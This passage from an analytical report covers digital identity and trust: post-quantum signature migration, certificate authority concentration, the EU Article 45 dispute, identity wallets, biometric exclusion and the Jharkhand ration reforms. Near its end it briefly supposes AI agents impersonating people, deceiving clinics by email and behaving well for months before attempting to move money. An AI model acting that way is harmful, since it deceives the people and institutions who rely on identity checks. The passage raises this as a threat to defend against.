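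The confusion was worse because Anthropic had published a separate result on November 30 about structured lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's two main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that improves relative to earlier attacks as keys get longer. At the key sizes in use, it needs far more computation than those attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, gives this assessment in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

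A lattice result of this kind justifies preparing alternatives, but not staying with RSA or elliptic curves, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

### What a change of algorithm requires

Encryption is the more urgent part of the move to quantum-resistant cryptography, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them years later. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the key. This is why a US executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect the encryption keys of their most important systems, but until 2031 for signatures. Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish everything, but Otto reports that the order moved that final deadline to 2030 (*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues,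 2026) lists the standards that NIST wants to replace and their successors.

To replace a signature algorithm, relying parties must first accept the new signatures alongside the old, then issuers must start using the new ones, and finally relying parties must stop accepting the old ones. An attacker who can break the old algorithm can keep exploiting it until the slowest relying party has completed that last step.

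Browsers update every few weeks, so their main difficulty is the size of the new signatures and keys. A typical secure connection carries five signatures (two on certificates, two on log receipts and one fresh one from the website) and two public keys. With a 256-bit curve, each signature or key takes 64 bytes, for a total of 448. The smallest version of ML-DSA has 2,420-byte signatures and 1,312-byte keys, which brings the total to 14,724 bytes and would slow many connections.

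Merkle Tree Certificates, a design that Google and Cloudflare have been testing, remove most of this. The CA puts a large batch of certificates into a Merkle tree, like those in transparency logs, and signs only the top value. The browser maker sends recent top values to browsers in the background. A website sends its public key, one fresh signature and a proof that its certificate is in the tree. For a batch of a million certificates, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, which brings the total to 4,372 bytes. The design also makes logging unavoidable, because a certificate outside the tree has no proof. A browser that has not received the latest top values needs a larger, ordinary certificate.

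**Passports** change much more slowly. A state can't put a new signature on the chip of a passport it has already issued, and many passports are valid for ten years. A ten-year passport issued this month with an old algorithm will be in use until December 2036. If someone breaks the algorithm before then, border officers will have to look up each old passport in the issuing state's records or treat its chip as unproven.

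On the telephone network, callers' companies can't rely on the new signatures until all receiving companies have software to verify them. Many networks also send each signed message in a single packet of about 1,500 bytes. An ML-DSA signature alone is larger than that, so these networks would have to change how they carry the message.

A government can reissue the credential in a **wallet** within days, but the private key is stored in the phone's protected hardware, which may not support the new algorithm. Some people would need a new phone. The privacy features are less ready for the change. There is no widely used post-quantum replacement for RSA blind signatures, and Longfellow, the zero-knowledge scheme described earlier, would need new proofs for credentials that the state signs with ML-DSA.

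### Being able to switch again

Post-quantum algorithms can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack that halved the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a further US signature standard. *Full-Key Recovery and Forgery from One MQOM v2.1 Signature* (2026) shows how to compute a signer's private key from a single signature in another new scheme. Fortunately, neither scheme was a finished standard. But an organisation that builds one algorithm permanently into its devices is relying on nobody finding such an attack for as long as the devices last.

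CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine algorithms with different mathematical foundations. If a relying party requires both an ML-DSA signature and an RSA signature, a forger has to break both algorithms. If each algorithm had an independent 5% chance of failing within ten years, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. This protection disappears if the relying party accepts either signature alone. CIRG also advises using the highest security level that a system can support, although an ML-DSA signature then takes 4,627 bytes, which makes the size problem worse.

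The NSA wants buyers to insist on enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. Estonia benefited from such spare capacity in 2017 because its cards already contained a second algorithm and a way to install new certificates. Without these features, it would have had to print several hundred thousand new cards while the old ones were suspended.

The treasurer's company is in a better position than most governments because its anchor is one public key on laptops that the security office can reach within a day. It should give each laptop a second public key now, from a different family of algorithms, and keep the matching private key offline. If the first algorithm fails, the office can use that private key to sign an update that removes the first public key.

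## Concentration of power over who is trusted

The treasurer's company can replace its trust anchor because it controls both the signing key and the laptops. Most people depend on anchors that someone else controls. Whoever controls an anchor can decide whom to admit or remove, and may be able to create a false identity without anyone noticing.

| System | Who can admit | Who can remove | Who could secretly create a false or duplicate identity |
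|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | CAs admit websites, and browser makers admit CAs | The CA, or a browser maker that removes the CA | Any trusted CA, until someone spots the log entry |
| EU wallet | The state | The state | The state |
| World's iris scans | World | World, though it can't easily single out one person | World, by listing people it never scanned |
| Clear Human Web (proposed) | Issuers admit people, and the keeper of the issuer list admits issuers | The state, the issuer or the keeper of the list | An issuer that signs extra tokens |
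| Wallet app on a phone | The phone's maker, by giving the app access to the hardware | The phone's maker, by blocking the app | Not the phone's maker alone, which lacks the state's key |

Private operators also need governments to tolerate them. Larkin and DiResta report that Colombia recently ordered World to close there immediately and permanently.

### Who certifies the web

A few certificate authorities issue most web certificates, although their shares depend on what is counted. W3Techs' *Market share yearly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026) counts websites, as of November 11. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026), a ranking by a data vendor, counts certificates issued.

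| CA | Share of websites | Share of certificates issued |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | 67.5% | 54.5% |
| GlobalSign | 22.1% | Not available |
| Google Trust Services | Not listed | 13.5% |
| Sectigo | 4.6% | 11.2% |
| Amazon | Not listed | 9.2% |
| GoDaddy | 3.6% | Not available |
| DigiCert | 1.6% | Not available |

GlobalSign's 22.1% probably includes many sites with Google certificates, because GlobalSign has signed Google's root keys so that older devices accept them. A second count, W3Techs' *Percentages of websites using various SSL certificate authorities* (2026), supports this. It attributes 70.5% of the sites that use Cloudflare's DNS service to GlobalSign, and Cloudflare gets many of its customers' certificates from Google.

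W3Techs was probably counting Let's Encrypt's customers under the name of another CA, IdenTrust, which had signed Let's Encrypt's root key. This would explain why, in W3Techs's yearly history, Let's Encrypt's share appears to jump from 9.2% in January 2024 to 63.3% a year later, while IdenTrust's falls from 55.3% to 0.1%.

An outage at a CA is more serious when the CA has a large market share. Suppose all of Let's Encrypt's customers have 47-day certificates and renew them every 30 days. If Let's Encrypt stopped issuing, the first sites would fail after 17 days and the last after 47, and two-thirds of the web would have to find another CA in that time. A large market share doesn't make it easier for a CA to forge certificates, since even a CA with 0.1% of the market can certify any domain.

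Browser makers have more power than any CA. They decide which CAs and transparency logs their browsers trust, and they can change the requirements for that trust. Mozilla tightened its rules on CAs' transparency, documentation and audits this year. Hardman points out that Google runs online services, runs a CA that certifies them, and decides which CAs its browser trusts.

In May 2026 Google told its cloud customers to make sure their systems accepted all of its root keys, because it was about to switch many services to a different chain of certificates. It also told them to stop "pinning", or accepting only certificates they had chosen in advance. This was sensible advice for avoiding outages, but it left customers relying more on Google's judgment.

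### Any one authority, or several together

A browser that trusts 100 CAs accepts a certificate from any of them. Suppose each CA has a 0.1% chance per year of a failure that produces a false certificate, and that failures are independent. The chance that none of the 100 fails in a year is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so the chance of at least one failure is 9.5%. Over ten years, that chance rises to 63%.

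Now suppose a certificate needs the approval of three out of five authorities, and each has a 1% chance of failing, ten times as high as before. The chance that at least three fail is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. (The 10 is the number of ways to choose three authorities out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four.) Five mediocre authorities that have to agree are therefore much safer than 100 good ones that can each act alone. Threshold signing, described earlier, can enforce such a rule, but each authority also has to check the applicant for itself.

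This result depends heavily on the authorities failing independently. If there is also a 0.1% chance per year that someone finds a flaw in software that all five use, the total risk rises to about 0.101%, roughly 100 times what it was. The authorities might also buy their face checks from the same vendor, and then one good face swap could fool all five.

AI makes shared flaws easier to find. Mozilla reports that testing with Anthropic's Claude Mythos uncovered hundreds of hidden vulnerabilities in Firefox, a browser whose code has been open to inspection for decades. Mozilla used the results to fix Firefox, but an attacker with a similar tool could look for one flaw in a program that many authorities run.

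With 100 CAs that can each act alone, shared software makes a year with at least one failure less likely, because failures tend to happen together. But in a bad year many CAs fail at once, and browsers can't simply remove them all.

Joint approval also makes it easier to turn honest people away. The table assumes that five authorities make errors independently, each approving an impostor 1% of the time and refusing an honest applicant 5% of the time.

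| Approvals needed | Impostor gets in | Honest applicant is refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 4.9% | 0.00003% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| All five | 0.00000001% | 22.6% |

Outages follow the same pattern. If any one authority is enough, an applicant can use another when one is offline, but under the three-of-five rule nobody can get a certificate while three are offline. Three of five is a reasonable compromise in this example, but a government that can give orders to three of the authorities can approve a false identity or block a real one. Five authorities in the same country are therefore not independent, even if they share no software.

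### The dispute over Article 45

In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise qualified website certificates, which name a site's owner and come from state-supervised issuers. The proposal became Article 45 of the revised eIDAS regulation, the EU's law on electronic identity. It raised the question of whether governments or browser makers should decide whom a browser trusts.

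*Qualified certificates for website authentication* (Niestadt, 2023), a briefing for the European Parliament, sets out the governments' case. The Commission believed the certificates would reduce fraud by showing people who was behind a website. But browser makers, most of them American, did not include the certificates in their root stores or display them clearly, so consumers couldn't use them. Bundesdruckerei, a German government IT security company, said the certificates would also strengthen European sovereignty.

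Supporters could also point to public accountability. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* explains that issuers of qualified certificates are legally liable and must pass an assessment at least every 24 months. A browser maker can remove a CA under its own policy without asking a regulator.

The Parliament was divided. Romana Jerković, who led its work on the law, proposed deleting the change. One committee wanted to let browsers reject the certificates if they could show that these significantly undermined users' security.

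Opposition to the EU's proposed eIDAS reform peaked in November 2023, when about 500 security experts, researchers and organisations signed an open letter after negotiators had privately agreed on a near-final text. According to the Internet Society UK Chapter's *Joint statement of scientists and NGOs on the EU's proposed eIDAS reform* (2023), the text would have required browsers to trust CAs and keys chosen by EU governments. *How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?*, a page from the campaign Last Chance for eIDAS, warns that a malicious CA among them could help someone intercept traffic to any website.

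Companies that build browsers and other internet software also objected, in Mozilla's *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU’s eIDAS Regulation* (2023). Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) warned that the article would make it harder for browsers to enforce security requirements and could hold back web security for decades. The Internet Governance Project's *Fragmenting the web* (2023) called the plan "a solution in search of a problem".

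The earlier arithmetic partly supports the critics. If browsers had to add 50 state-approved CAs to their existing 100, the chance of at least one failure per year would rise from 9.5% to 13.9%, even if the new CAs were as careful as the old ones. Browser makers would also lose the power to remove a careless CA, which is their best way of dealing with one.

### What the final text requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) kept browsers' duty to recognise the certificates and display the owner's identity, but its preamble limits what recognition means. Browsers must not deny the link between a domain and the owner named in the certificate, but they may secure connections and authenticate domains with whatever technology they consider best. Courts use the preamble to interpret the law, but it doesn't create binding rules by itself, so this freedom is less protected than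 it would be in an article of the regulation.

Article 45a lets a browser maker take measures against particular certificates only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must then notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the issuer and the certificate's owner in writing. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end those measures. Google removed Entrust over years of poor compliance, but that alone probably wouldn't justify rejecting qualified certificates under this article.

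The technical rules that apply from January 2027 remove much of the danger of interception. The European Commission allows two main arrangements:

- The qualified certificate secures the connection itself. Its issuer then has to be in the browser's own root store as well as on a state's list.
- An ordinary certificate secures the connection, and a separate qualified certificate linked to it names the owner. The issuer of the second certificate doesn't need a place in the browser's root store.

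Browser makers have prepared for the second arrangement. Chromium contains code that fetches the qualified certificate separately from the one that secures the connection. A Mozilla developer added a list of trust anchors for qualified certificates to Firefox 146 (keeler, *include qwac trust anchors*).

Under either arrangement, a state-approved issuer that browsers don't otherwise trust can't make them accept a false connection to bank.example. So the critics' worst fear hasn't come true, partly because several of their main arguments addressed a draft that differed from the final law, as *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* notes. A careless issuer could still attach a bank's legal name to an impostor's site, and the browser maker would have to go through the Article 45a procedure to stop displaying the name.

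### Wallets and the power of issuers

Identity wallets give states a more direct power, because a person has no credential unless the state signs it. Designers of digital credentials argued about this in a mailing-list discussion reproduced by Gropper (2025). Manu Sporny, who runs a credentials company, summarised one critic's complaint that the designers had catered too much to large government issuers and so further entrenched the existing balance of power.

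Daniel Hardman thought it dangerous to let governments decide who the rest of the world should believe is human. He was willing to use a government's enrolment process, but wanted a named official to sign each personhood credential, much as a judge signs an adoption decree. A tribal elder could then sign one with the same standing. This would make it clearer who was responsible for a decision. But a government could still choose or dismiss its officials, and a bank could still refuse a credential signed by an elder.

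Sporny agreed that governments should not be the only source, though he expected them to remain a main one for some time. He recommended many issuers and "many equivalent roots of trust", along with proofs that don't send information back to the issuer. He admitted that nobody yet had a truly compelling way to get that many issuers and roots of trust.

Having several issuers of credentials protects people from being shut out by one of them, since someone refused by a government could try a notary or a bank. But a site that accepts any of ten issuers can be deceived by a false credential from any one of them, just as a browser that trusts 100 certificate authorities (CAs) can be deceived by a false certificate from any of those.

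An issuer can claim far more IDs than the number of people it has verified. Larkin and DiResta report that Humanity Protocol, a company that identifies people by their palms, claimed more than 8 million IDs. In a leaked recording from June 2025, its founder said that many belonged to bots and that the number of people verified was approaching a million. The company later said that not all IDs had completed verification.

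One issuer can dominate even when there are many. Porcelli cites a finding that in US states that require age checks, one provider serves over 60% of the sites that do them. It often asks people for a face photo, a government ID and the name of the site they want to visit. ID.me, an American company that keeps its users' data in a central database, says it has over 157 million users and serves 21 federal agencies.

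**Open issuer lists** let anyone see which issuers a site accepts. In the Clear Human Web, the list's keeper would be responsible for removing an issuer that signed tokens for bots. The keeper would need published rules for admission and removal, a way to suspend an issuer quickly, and an appeals process run by someone else.

A website that disagreed with the keeper could use a different list, whereas it can't choose the root store in its visitors' browsers. Most sites would probably stay with the most popular list, because a site that dropped a large issuer would turn away everyone who had tokens only from that issuer.

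**Public logs** expose false certificates to people who check them, but they don't show whom an issuer refused. If the state of Ana, the wallet user from the earlier examples, secretly issued a second PID in her name, a public log would help her only if it recorded PIDs in a form that she could search and others couldn't. Estonia has a related online tool that shows citizens who has looked at their personal data, when and why. It helps against officials who snoop, but the state still controls the records behind it.

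### Unlinkable proofs and revocation

The state can still take away Ana's credential, even though unlinkable proofs stop websites and issuers from working out where she has used it. In the Clear Human Web, she could still spend the tokens on her phone after the state revoked her PID, but she couldn't get new ones. With 30-day epochs, she would be shut out of every participating site within 30 days of the revocation, unless another issuer accepted something other than a PID.

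A more advanced zero-knowledge proof wouldn't change this, because it would still have to show that the PID is valid. An unlinkable system could let the state exclude Ana sooner, since a site that checks the PID's status at every visit would reject her immediately. The delay built into tokens gives her some time to object, but a thief with her phone gets the same time.

States need the power to revoke credentials because people lose phones and criminals obtain false identities, but an official could also use that power against a journalist or a political opponent. Technology can't distinguish a justified revocation from an abusive one, so anyone whose credential is revoked needs to be told the reason and be able to challenge the decision before an independent court. Larkin and DiResta make a similar point about private issuers, arguing that although zero-knowledge proofs reveal less data,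 people still need a way to dispute a wrong decision.

Under EU law, an official electronic attestation of a fact about someone, such as a professional qualification, loses its validity as soon as the issuer revokes it, and nobody may restore it. Someone who successfully appeals the revocation therefore needs a new attestation. A national supervisor can also order a wallet provider to suspend its service if the provider ignores an order to fix a fault, which would affect all of that wallet's users.

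### Dependence on phone makers

A wallet also relies on the companies that make phones and browsers. Ana's private key is in her phone's protected hardware, which the wallet app can use only as the operating system permits. Websites increasingly request credentials through the Digital Credentials API, which passes each request to a wallet via the browser or operating system.

Web Platform DX's *Digital credentials* lists support in Safari 26 and Chrome 141, both from September 2025, but none in Firefox. Google's *Digital Credentials API* names Google Wallet as an early adopter, with Samsung Wallet and 1Password to follow. On many Android phones, Google therefore supplies the operating system, the browser and one of the wallets competing to answer a request for credentials.

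The interface is an open standard, so other companies can build wallets for it. That makes it harder for Google or Apple to reserve the interface for their own wallets, but they could still change it, remove a wallet from their app stores or stop supporting an older phone. They can't sign a false PID because they don't have the state's key, but a phone maker could alter its own software to try to use Ana's key without her agreement, as malware can.

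The result combines the weaknesses of both approval rules. An impostor can succeed if the state alone makes a mistake, and Ana is cut off if any one of the state, the wallet provider or the phone maker stops serving her. If each has a 1% chance per year of wrongly cutting her off, the chance that at least one does is about 3%. A state can avoid relying on the phone maker by also offering a smart card, as Estonia does, but the state then relies on the maker of the card's chip, as Estonia's flawed cards showed in 2017.

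## People who cannot or will not be verified

Ana, the wallet user in the earlier examples, could lose her credential, but many people never get one. Their reasons differ, so a remedy that helps one group may not help another.

| Group | What goes wrong | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| People with no official identity document | They have nothing to show an issuer | Someone trusted who can vouch for them |
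| People whose document isn't accepted where they live | The issuer turns down genuine papers | An issuer that accepts foreign papers |
| People without a suitable phone | They have nowhere to keep a key | A paper credential or smart card |
| People whom biometrics reject | The software doesn't recognise a genuine face or finger | A member of staff who can overrule the software |
| People who need anonymity | They would have to identify themselves to the issuer | Access without a credential |

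### Missing papers and missing phones

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, had no official proof of identity in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. More than half were children whose births nobody registered. The total was 850 million in 2021 and just over 1 billion in 2017. The 2024 figures are the latest from the *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset*, which the bank publishes every three years.

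An unregistered child can easily become an adult without papers. An overview of the previous edition of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* found that at least 90 of 175 countries require everyone to show a birth certificate when they register for an ID. Among adults without an ID in low-income countries, 46% blamed the documents they had to supply, 44% the distance to an office and 40% the cost. About 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card, so they may be unable to use a phone-based credential even if they get one.

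Migrants and refugees may have genuine papers that the local system doesn't accept. At least 94 countries let non-nationals register in the main national ID system, but in many others they may not be able to. Stateless people have no government to issue them a passport. *Asia-Pacific digital identity rollout reveals widening regional divide* (Liang, 2026) reports concerns that digital identity systems could exclude them further.

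Requiring a phone excludes a much larger group. Women's World Banking's *How policymakers can close the digital ID gender gap* estimates that 3.4 billion people lack mobile internet access. Eichholtzer (2026), a World Bank specialist, warns in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* of a "smartphone trap", in which a wallet that needs an expensive device shuts out the poorest people. Even in the surveyed countries that offer an online digital ID, only about 32% of adults said they owned one and 23% had used it.

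### Genuine people whom software rejects

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five complete remote proofing systems with the US General Services Administration. The 3,991 participants photographed their identity cards and took selfies on their own phones. The best system rejected 10.5% of these genuine applicants, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%.

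Participants never learned whether a system had accepted them, so they couldn't try again after a rejection, as real applicants often can. On the other hand, the results leave out people who gave up midway, some for technical reasons.

One of the five systems rejected 15.8% of participants on average, and it rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often. The test that Fatima and colleagues used to call two systems equitable could only detect large differences. For the best system, a group's rejection rate counted as equal if it was anywhere between 6% and 15%, so the system could have rejected one group more than twice as often as another and still passed.

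Lighting and phone model also affect how often liveness checks reject genuine people. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial checks on photos of 634 volunteers, taken with three phone models. The vendors had set their software to reject 1% of genuine people. In office lighting, seven of the nine checks wrongly rejected fewer than 3% of people on every phone. In dim light, only one did. Another check rejected practically nobody in office lighting, but in dim light it rejected 66% of people photographed with an iPhone 14 and 4% of those photographed with a Samsung Galaxy S22.

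*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) explains that the differences by skin tone arise partly because liveness checks based on fine skin texture are sensitive to how different skin tones reflect light. It also cites a training method that narrowed the gap without reducing the software's overall accuracy, so at least part of the problem is fixable.

Even a small error rate affects many people when a whole continent uses a system. If everyone in the EU, roughly 450 million people, went through one check that wrongly rejects 1%, it would turn away 4.5 million. A person with worn fingerprints or an old phone is likely to fail again. If half of those rejected have a lasting problem of this kind, 2.25 million people will stay locked out however often they try. If failures were random instead, only 45,000 people would fail twice, and repeated attempts would solve the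 problem.

### What better forgeries do to honest applicants

A face or liveness check produces a score, and the operator sets the minimum passing score. Suppose genuine applicants average 70 points and forgeries average 40, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. AI tools then raise the forgeries' average to 50. The last column shows a group of genuine people who average only 65, perhaps because the software was trained on few faces like theirs.

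| Situation | Forgeries accepted | Genuine people rejected | Rejected in the lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old forgeries, pass mark 50 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Better forgeries, pass mark 50 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Better forgeries, pass mark 60 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% |

Raising the pass mark to 60 only restores the operator's old level of security, and the operator now rejects nearly seven times as many honest people. The lower-scoring group is hurt most. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes more generally that a single threshold can produce different error rates for different groups. The scores here are invented, and a better detector could separate genuine people from forgeries again. Until an operator has one, it can protect honest applicants only by accepting more forgeries or by offering another way in.

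### Food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence of how stricter checks affect people comes from the Indian state of Jharkhand. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied a reform that required people to pass a biometric check against Aadhaar, India's identity database, before collecting subsidised food. Of the 132 administrative areas (blocks) in the experiment, 87 were randomly chosen to start the checks early, and the other 45 started later. To measure theft, the researchers compared the grain the government sent to ration dealers with the grain households said they received.

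The fingerprint check alone did not reduce theft, and it made collecting food harder, especially for vulnerable people. Drèze and colleagues explain in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that false identities had never been the main problem. At most 3% of ration cards were fake, while about 20% of the grain went missing, largely because dealers gave people less than they were owed or recorded handouts that never happened. A fingerprint check can't stop a dealer from handing over less grain than they record.

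In July 2017 the state began cutting deliveries to dealers whose electronic records showed undistributed grain. Many dealers had already disposed of that grain. In the blocks that had received the check early, an additional 1.6 million people, 13% of recipients, got no food that month. Recipients bore 49% of the reduction in deliveries over the next few months. The state suspended the policy within four months. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million genuine recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

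They also conclude that corruption fell. Drèze and colleagues object that it fell only after the cuts in deliveries, which affected all the blocks, so the evidence for the fall comes from a before-and-after comparison and not from the randomised experiment. They add that the state was mostly recovering grain stolen earlier, and that the effect faded within three months. This criticism of the claimed benefit seems fair, but it doesn't weaken the evidence of harm, which both sides accept.

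The cuts also removed an informal safety net. Before the cuts, a dealer could give rice to a widow whose fingerprints the machine didn't recognise, because the government was paying. Afterwards, the dealer would have lost that rice from the next delivery.

### When having no proof looks like fraud

Someone without a credential attracts little suspicion while many honest people lack one too. This changes as the credential spreads. Let π be the share of users who are fraudsters, b the share of fraudsters without a proof and g the share of honest users without one. The probability that a person without a proof is a fraudster is

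πb / (πb + (1 − π)g)

Suppose that 1% of users are fraudsters and 90% of fraudsters have no proof.

| Honest users without a proof | Chance that a person without a proof is a fraudster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 2% | 31% |

People without a proof have not changed their behavior, but a bank now has much more reason to turn them away. If it did, it would still be wrong about more than two-thirds of them.

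Officials in Jharkhand made this mistake on a large scale. In 2017 the state cancelled at least 300,000 ration cards that people had not linked to Aadhaar, and listed the removal of "fake ration cards" among its achievements. The survey by Muralidharan and colleagues indicates that most of the cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste. Drèze and colleagues say that nobody informed the cardholders, and that a card was a matter of life and death for some families, including that of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died that September after prolonged hunger.

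Whether to refuse someone depends on the harm each mistake would do as well as on the probability of fraud. If a wrongful refusal does harm H and a successful fraud does harm F, refusal makes sense only when the probability of fraud is above H/(H + F). Suppose a month without rice hurts a poor family ten times as much as a false claim costs the state. The state should then refuse only if it is more than 91% sure of fraud. For a €1 million company payment, where a day's delay might cost €1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. A 31% probability of fraud therefore justifies holding the payment for another check, but not withholding the food.

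### The case for unverified use

A right to unverified use would let people do ordinary things online, such as reading a page or asking for medical advice, without proving anything about themselves. One argument for this right is that verification systems make errors, so any universal requirement will shut out some people who have done nothing wrong.

Someone hiding from a violent former partner, a worker reporting an employer's crimes and a dissident may all have valid documents but good reasons to stay anonymous. Personhood credentials solve only part of their problem, because the issuer still has to check who they are. The dissident may have to request a credential from the state they fear, which could later revoke it. Hiding a network address takes a separate tool such as Tor, and Porcelli notes that Tor users are among the people websites most often ask to prove they are human.

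Opponents reply that machines will crowd people out of any service that admits everyone. Porcelli cites figures showing that automated programs produced more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. CAPTCHA puzzles no longer keep them out. In *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation*, Ide and Sharma cite one study in which only 48.5% of people solved a CAPTCHA on their first try and another in which bots were faster and more accurate than people.

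The traffic figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes search engines and other useful programs, and because a program reading a page doesn't usually stop a person from reading it. The reply is much stronger for things that are scarce or that somebody counts, such as medical appointments, votes and comments to a legislature. A right to vote any number of times without verification would make the vote meaningless, whereas a right to read without verification would bring websites some extra traffic.

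### What people want from a personhood credential

Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people online about personhood credentials and asked them to sketch designs. Many were sceptical, partly because they couldn't judge the risks of a new technology. Their willingness to use one depended on which data the issuer wanted, how familiar and sensitive that data was, and whether the credential was for something like banking or healthcare. They also cared whether the issuer was a government or a company, and whether they would enrol online or in person. Some thought the credentials could make games and surveys fairer.

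Participants suggested credentials that expire, regular biometric checks that the right person is still using them, and government supervision of issuers. These measures would make credentials harder to lend or steal, but the biometric checks would hurt people they wrongly reject. With a 1% wrongful rejection rate and a check every month, about 11% of honest users would fail at least once a year if failures were random. Government supervision wouldn't reassure a dissident. The sample was small, and online interviews would have missed people without internet access.

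### Which fallbacks let impostors back in

Each fallback that helps honest people could also help an impostor, though some are much riskier than others.

| Fallback | Main opening for an impostor |
|---|---|
| In-person check | A look-alike, a good forgery or a bribe |
| Paper credential | Copying, unless somebody compares the photo |
| Vouching by a local institution | A corrupt or deceived voucher |
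| Several kinds of issuer | The most careless issuer |
| Small unverified allowance | Many false users sharing the allowance |
| Proof only for risky actions | Any harmful action that the operator thought was safe |

In-person checks are more affordable than they may sound. If each of the 4.5 million people wrongly rejected in the earlier example needs 20 minutes with a staff member, the work comes to 1.5 million hours, or about 900 full-time jobs across the EU. Mobile offices would add to the cost but help people who live far away.

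Moving the same check to a phone or video call would be a serious mistake, because an AI agent can make millions of calls but can't visit an office. Suppose impostors also make 4.5 million attempts and the software stops 93% of them, about the minimum NIST allows for liveness tests. If all the rejected impostors then used the fallback, they would make up nearly half of its applicants.

Paper credentials suit people without phones. Benin's national ID, C'est moi, works offline with a QR code. Anyone can photocopy such a code, even a digitally signed one, so the person checking it also needs a signed photo to compare with the holder's face. Eichholtzer also suggests cloud wallets, which don't require an expensive phone but bring back the risk of a stolen password or a careless help desk.

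Drèze and colleagues think smart cards would have suited Jharkhand better than fingerprints. Whoever has the card can use it, so a neighbour can collect food for someone too ill to walk. A thief can use it too, but a month's rice is a small loss compared with what genuine recipients lost because of the biometric checks.

Vouching already has official uses. At least 60 countries let people who lack the usual documents register another way, and India lets the head of a family support a relative's enrolment. Capping the number of people each clinic or school can vouch for limits the damage from corruption. If 10,000 clinics and schools may each vouch for 200 people a year, they can enrol 2 million. If 1% of them are corrupt and use their whole allowance on false identities, they create 20,000. Without a cap, a single corrupt clinic could create that many. Whoever vouches should also meet each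 applicant in person, since an AI agent could deceive a busy clinic by email.

A second issuer can help people the first one couldn't verify, but only if it accepts different evidence. In at least 65 countries, people need the national ID to open a bank account, so a credential issued by a bank would not help people without the ID, but it would give impostors another issuer to attack.

An **unverified allowance** limits how many places bots can take, but bots can still crowd out the honest people it is meant for. Suppose a legislature accepts 1,000 comments and reserves 100 places for unverified people, chosen by lot. If 50 honest people and 4,950 bots apply, each honest person has a 2% chance of getting a place. The bots can't take the other 900 places, but they would get about 99 of the 100 reserved ones. Libraries could reduce this problem by giving each visitor one single-use paper code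 without recording a name. An attacker would then have to send people to collect codes, while a dissident could comment without identifying themselves to anyone.

**Asking for proof only when someone attempts a risky action** reduces the number of honest people who are checked. If 5% of the 450 million people do something risky in a year, a 1% error rate wrongly stops 225,000 people, compared with 4.5 million if everyone is checked. The operator has to check the action itself, even if the account has looked harmless, because an AI agent can behave well for months before it tries to move money.

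This approach works badly when the protected action is also essential, such as handing out food rations. In that case, the office can hand over the food even if a check fails, record the failure and investigate later. An impostor might get a month's rice, but repeated failures under one name would soon attract attention.
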